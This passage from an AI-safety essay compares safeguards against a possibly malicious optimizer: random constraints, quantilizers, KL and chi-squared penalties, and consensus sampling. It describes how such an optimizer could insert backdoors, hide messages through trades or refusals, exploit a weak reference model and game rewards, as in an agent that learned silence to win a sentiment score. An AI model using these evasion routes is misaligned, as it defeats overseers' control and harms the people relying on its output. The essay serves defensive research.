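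If the optimizer has enough independent choices of wording, it may be able to satisfy parity checks with linear algebra instead of trial and error. The search becomes much harder when the constraint also restricts choices that interact, such as the database and the code that queries it. UniGen and similar tools can solve some problems of this kind when a formula defines the correct set, but *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014) notes that random parity constraints make solutions harder to find. Checks that each involve only a few variables are easier to satisfy, but they lose the independence that the proofs require.

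Fischer points out that a weaker constraint, one that some dangerous answers satisfy, may be enough if the optimizer has too little computing power to find them. Suppose a system can write a million correct programs a second but only a thousand dangerous ones. With m = 2²⁰, it typically finds an acceptable program in about a second and a dangerous one in about 17 minutes. If overseers stop it after ten seconds, it almost always has an acceptable program, and has a dangerous one only about 1% of the time. This protection disappears if the optimizer can add a backdoor to any program it writes with almost no extra computation.

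AISI suggests isolating the key elements of a solution and restricting those instead of the whole text. Overseers could list forty design decisions and hash only those, which would make the search manageable. A commenter on Fischer's post similarly suggested readable constraints for a compiler that change at random, such as "Use only 3 registers". At the clinic, overseers could toss a coin and tell the optimizer which database to use. The optimizer would lose that choice but keep every choice the overseers hadn't thought to list.

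## Is staying close to trusted models or people a better safeguard?

Uniform sampling offers little protection when most correct answers are dangerous. Suppose half of all programs that pass the clinic's tests leave the database without a password, but careful programmers make that mistake only once in a hundred programs. Sampling from the careful programmers' work would be much safer than sampling from all correct programs. Several proposals build on this idea by keeping the optimizer close to a distribution that overseers have reason to trust, such as the behaviour of people or other AI models, so nobody has to count the correct answers.

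### The best part of a trusted distribution

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its trusted probability. If p(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is p(a)/q for actions in the top fraction and zero for those below it. An action on the border gets something in between. So for every action

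Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ p(a)·c(a)

Sampling from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution's actions causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows what the harm is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives limits of 10 times for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1%. Because this bounds the largest probability ratio, it limits rare harms that a KL bound would allow.

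If half of the careful programmers' programs pass the clinic's tests, overseers can pick one of the passing programs at random. This is quantilizing with q = 1/2, and the chosen program has at most a 2% chance of lacking a password. A uniform sampler over correct programs is also a quantilizer, but its "trusted" distribution is random text. If only one text in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is correct, the factor 1/q is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large for the theorem to give a useful bound.

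The factor of 1/q can be reached in practice. If one in ten careful programmers leaves patient records unencrypted, and those programs run fastest, a quantilizer that keeps the fastest tenth will always choose a program that leaves the records unencrypted.

Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same guarantee earns more utility. Any strategy that gives an action a probability above p(a)/q breaks the guarantee if all the harm lies in that action. The best strategy within this limit gives the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability and the rest none. According to *when to use quantilization*, agents whose score includes a penalty for unusual actions lack this protection because they tend to settle on one action. If four programs score equally well, such an agent always returns the one people write most often. A KL penalty avoids this particular failure because it also rewards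 entropy.

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the hidden effects of an action are only harmful. If they can also be very beneficial, selecting by the visible score may remove the benefits, and only pure imitation (q = 1) keeps a lower limit on the total.

Repeated decisions are a more serious problem for exploitable search. Suppose one trusted program in ten has a certain feature. Ten programs drawn independently would all have it once in ten billion times. But if the feature slightly improves the score, a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth for each component will produce it all ten times. Overseers can limit this by ranking whole ten-component systems instead, so that no system becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under trusted sampling. An online discussion of quantilizers gives the example of a program that buys or sells a single share every minute. Either choice is ordinary,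 but if another computer records the trades as bits and runs the resulting file, they can encode a malicious program.

Quantilizing is easy when q is not too small. Overseers can draw 1,000 programs from the trusted source and choose one at random from the ten best. An even simpler method is to return the best of n draws, which makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the trusted source. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a limit of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats on the resulting KL divergence from that source. For two draws the limit is 0.28 bits, the same as for a choice between two survivors of Fischer's random constraint.

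Neither method uses the untrusted optimizer, so the results can be no better than the trusted source's best answer. If a good answer appears only once in 2⁴⁰ draws, overseers need the optimizer to search for it, and they must again check that it sampled fairly. One suggestion is to train the optimizer against a second system that predicts whether each answer came from the optimizer or the trusted source.

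### Human continuations

A commenter on *Unexploitable search* preferred a KL penalty based on human work to Pfau and Irving's game. Overseers would stop the optimizer partway through a task and ask a person to continue from there as effectively and safely as possible. A second model would learn to imitate these continuations, and training would penalize the optimizer for diverging from this model.

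The claimed advantage of staying close to trusted models or people is that it pushes the optimizer away from answers people would find highly anomalous, which probably include many attempts at exploitation. Suppose half of the correct programs use a flawed date package, but people choose it only once in 10,000 programs. An optimizer that always uses the package diverges from uniform sampling by one bit and from human behaviour by 13.3 bits, so a KL penalty for departing from human behaviour discourages this far more strongly than an entropy bonus.

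The game's defender first took the proposal for a penalty on distance from a base model, and objected that such a penalty has the same weakness as an entropy bonus over tokens. The commenter disagreed, and also disliked base models as a reference because they might be scheming or much less capable than people. After reading more about the proposal, the defender also worried that the method becomes a bottleneck once AI exceeds human ability, and that it needs people to keep supplying new continuations during training. For AI research tasks, the defender did not want to assume access to capable enough people or a steady supply of their work, but could imagine preferring the method if both were cheap.

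Penalizing departures from what trusted people would write also limits capability. If people would find a brilliant design once in a million attempts, always using it incurs a penalty of about 20 bits. A backdoor that people write equally rarely incurs the same penalty, so overseers who weaken the penalty to permit the design also weaken it for the backdoor.

The defender also asked how quickly training would correct a model that starts out malicious, for example one whose first lines import an insecure package. Having people continue the optimizer's own drafts should help. If they notice the package, they can remove it, and the imitator learns to do the same. But if they miss it, they will build on it, and the penalty then gives the optimizer no reason to stop importing it.

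### What an imitator cannot rule out

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference distribution in a KL penalty as a prior and the reward as evidence. If all correct answers earn the same reward, only the reference favors some over others, so the penalty is only as good a safeguard as the reference, which in practice is a model of the trusted people.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a good imitator can still be a poor reference. Suppose a careful programmer never sets a default password. An imitator with limited data can't rule this out, so it gives default passwords a probability of one in a thousand. The programmer's behaviour then diverges from the imitator's by only 0.0014 bits. An optimizer that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the programmer,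 because it sometimes sets a default password and the programmer never does.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length. For any situation that has never occurred, each hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the situation arises and then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. Past data can't distinguish the two. If describing the situation, the reward and the target takes 30 extra bits, the counterpart has about a billionth of the original's weight. Once the situation arises, an optimizer can switch to maximizing reward, and its total penalty for diverging from the imitator is about 30 bits, however long it continues.

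More human data barely helps. It raises the complexity of the simplest situation that has yet to occur, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem describes what a KL limit permits for any reward function, including a hidden objective with a short description. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the optimizer is dangerous by further assuming that near-maximal reward requires unsafe behaviour and that the optimizer is clever enough to find it. Also, no real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

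One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from the base model was capped at either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each silence as neutral, which earned half a point. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, after which the base model also predicted continued silence.

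A divergence budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce a pattern that the base model produces in only one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the base model to the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of cases (±4.1 points) and to the 20-nat agents in 88.7% (±3.6 points). Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make the silences rarer, so developers should limit total divergence rather than divergence per token.

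Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. If one of those hypotheses correctly describes the trusted person, the reference never gives an action more probability than that person would. Any policy within a given KL limit of the reference is then within the same limit of the person. The need for help declines over time, but nobody has a practical way to compute this reference for a language model.

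### Rewards with extreme errors

Problems can remain even with a perfect reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a reward that equals the true value of an answer plus an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential function, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the error, the true value need not improve at all.

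Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds t points with probability 1/t².

| Error that the policy favours | Usual probability | New probability | KL divergence | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 points | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.12 bits | about 20 points |
| Above 1,000,000 points | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 bits | about 20 points |

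The larger the error, the less often the policy needs it, and the cost falls while the gain stays the same.

Relaxing the penalty lets the true value grow without limit if that value has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have increased divergence from the trusted model by 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. However, they suspect that errors in real reward models aren't independent of quality, so light tails alone don't make the penalty safe.

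A pass-or-fail check can't produce extreme rewards, so the clinic's tests don't cause this failure. But the same calculation applies to hidden losses. If harm is heavy-tailed under the trusted distribution, a tiny KL divergence can add a large expected loss. Wahi makes the related point that a small shift is enough to exploit an error already close to the starting policy.

### Outcomes instead of actions

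*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalizing differences in the states a policy reaches instead of differences in its actions. In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the trusted policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. The paper also replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, which is the average ratio of the new probability to the trusted one, minus 1. This penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does.

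Their theorem assumes that the visible reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the trusted policy, and that the new policy never reaches states the trusted policy can't. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r)·(visible gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Suppose half of the trusted programmers' programs pass the clinic's tests, and r is 0.8. Sampling only from the passing half raises the visible reward by one standard deviation. Each passing program becomes twice as likely, so χ² is 1 and the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If an optimizer instead returns only the half of the passing programs that use MongoDB, the visible gain is the same. But this extra bit of selection raises χ² to 3, and the guaranteed gain in true reward falls to just below zero.

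The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best strength for each penalty. Higher is better.

| Environment | No penalty | Trusted policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
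| Watering robot | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing actions and penalizing outcomes are equivalent. In that setting, the χ² penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. The choice between penalizing actions and outcomes matters more for agents that act over many steps, such as one that maintains the clinic's server. To use the guarantee, overseers still need an estimate of r, which they can't observe directly.

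### Consensus sampling

Cohen and colleagues' cautious reference uses the lowest probability among plausible hypotheses. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar idea to actual models. Overseers have k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. They also choose a number of rounds, R. In each round they:

1. pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it;
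2. compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer;
3. return the answer with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all k.

If no answer passes in R rounds, the system abstains.

The proof of safety is short. A round draws answer y with a probability equal to the average over all k models. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average, so a round returns y with probability

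g(y) = the average of the s smallest probabilities of y

The average of the s smallest of the k numbers is at most the average of any s of them. So g(y) is at most the average probability that the s safest models give to y. Summing over all harmful answers shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of those models. With at most R rounds, the total risk is at most R times that average. Like the dangerous-share equation, the proof works for every set of harmful answers, so nobody has to define harm.

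Suppose the clinic has three models and assumes that two are safe. Programs A, B and C are sound, and D has a backdoor. Model 3 is malicious.

| Program | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| D | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.0001% |

A clinic that picked a model at random would get the backdoor a third of the time. Under consensus sampling, D still comes up in a third of the draws, but the system accepts it only three times in a million. Each round has about a 40% chance of returning a program, which is the total of the last column.

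| Rounds, R | Chance of abstaining | Chance of returning D | Guaranteed limit on D | Limit on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1 bit |
| 3 | 22% | 0.0002% | 0.0003% | 2 bits |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.00025% | 0.001% | 3.5 bits |

Kalai and colleagues prove that an answer leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits beyond what the safe models would reveal. The unsafe models' influence on the result is equivalent to choosing one of R answers drawn from the safe models alone or choosing to abstain, which makes R + 1 options. The limit therefore covers messages sent through refusals, which uniform sampling does not prevent. Leakage adds up over repeated answers here too. With R = 3, each answer can leak up to two bits, so Dalrymple's suggested allowance would permit one answer a day.

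Model 3 also keeps some influence over ordinary choices. If it always returned B, the average for B would rise to 40%, and B would make up 62% of the programs returned, compared with 40% of the safe models' own programs. This is harmless if B is sound, but if B has a flaw the safe models overlooked, Model 3 could make that flaw more common. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk about the method, Kalai recommended it for harms that safe models almost never cause, such as deliberate backdoors and hidden messages. If attempts to make safe models misbehave succeed 5% of the time, a guarantee that allows ten times that rate is useless.

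### Overlap and abstention

If each round returns an answer with probability Z, the probability that the system abstains after R rounds without an answer is (1 − Z)ᴿ. Z depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer. In the clinic example, the overlap is 30% + 30% + 20% = 80%. If two of the three models are safe, Z is at least half the overlap, whatever the third model does. With an overlap of 20%, the probability of abstaining is therefore at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% after ten rounds and 1% after 44.

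If a majority of the models are safe and the safe models overlap enough, a malicious minority can't force constant abstention. The risk bound holds even without a safe majority. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can abstain less often without a higher worst-case risk.

The main difficulty is that two safe models can overlap very little on long answers. Suppose they differ only in a small habit of style, and one follows it on 60% of lines and the other on 40%, with each line independent. Their overlap is at most 13% for a program of 100 lines and below two in a billion for 1,000 lines. Real models may overlap more, because a model that reads its own earlier lines tends to keep to the style it started with. But experiments on copyright protection found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

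Kalai and colleagues suggest using the method for tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer work, a small trusted model could write the answer while stronger models supply short hints and check the result. Overseers could also multiply the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but allows L more bits of leakage and multiplies the risk limit by 2ᴸ.

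The method grew out of work on copyright by Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023). They define a model as near access-free if it is at most a set factor more likely to produce any given text than a model that never saw the copyrighted work. To do this, they train models on separate parts of the data, so that for each work at least one model has never seen it, and sample only where the models agree. Their algorithm resembles consensus sampling with s = 1, but Kalai and colleagues allow some of the models to be malicious.

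### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on strings of 64 bits. One safe source produced uniformly random strings, and the other produced 1s 52% of the time. An unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 secret positions to spell a message. Consensus sampling suppressed longer messages more strongly because a safe source rarely produces them by chance. A random string matches a one-bit message half the time, so there was little basis for suppressing one. Each setting had 20,000 trials, so the 95% intervals extend at most about 0.7 percentage points either side of the measured rates.

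The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images from tokens. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its images. The table gives results for 30 prompts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Abstained | Returned a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
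| Random choice of source | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

Thirty prompts can't rule out a failure rate of several percent. The test was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Theory then predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, which all fall within the measured intervals. The unsafe source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it easy to spot.

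A subtler attacker could leave the model's probabilities unchanged but choose the random numbers used to sample from them. All the models would then give the image similar probabilities, so the system would probably accept it. Consensus sampling therefore needs outside randomness as much as uniform sampling does, and overseers must compute the probabilities themselves.

### How the methods compare

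| Method | What overseers must trust | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly uniform sampling | The check and the source of randomness | Harm to the dangerous share; leakage to zero | Training and verification that nobody has achieved for large correct sets |
| Quantilizer | The distribution it samples from | Expected harm to 1/q times that distribution's | About 1/q draws per answer |
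| KL penalty towards people | The people and the model that imitates them | Average divergence from the imitator | Human labour, and difficulty exceeding human ability |
| χ² penalty on outcomes | The base policy and the reward's correlation with true value | Loss of true reward | Estimating which states a policy reaches |
| Consensus sampling | At least s of the k models | Harm to R times the average of the safest s; leakage to log₂(R + 1) bits | Running k models, and abstaining when they disagree |

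For the clinic, a quantilizer based on careful programmers is better as long as they can do the work. It needs no training, and it protects against common omissions that uniform sampling would reproduce. Consensus sampling suits a clinic that has several capable models and suspects one of them, provided it asks for short answers or separate design decisions. Consensus sampling can't correct mistakes that the safe models share. If each safe model left 72% of its working programs insecure, as GPT-5.6-Sol did in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the limit on the risk of insecure code would be 72% with one round and meaningless with two.

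Uniform sampling has the advantage when no trusted source can produce good answers, or when every available model might share the same hidden objective. Overseers can also use both methods. The game's defender thought a KL penalty towards an imitator would be worth adding to the game, and wanted an experiment comparing the two.
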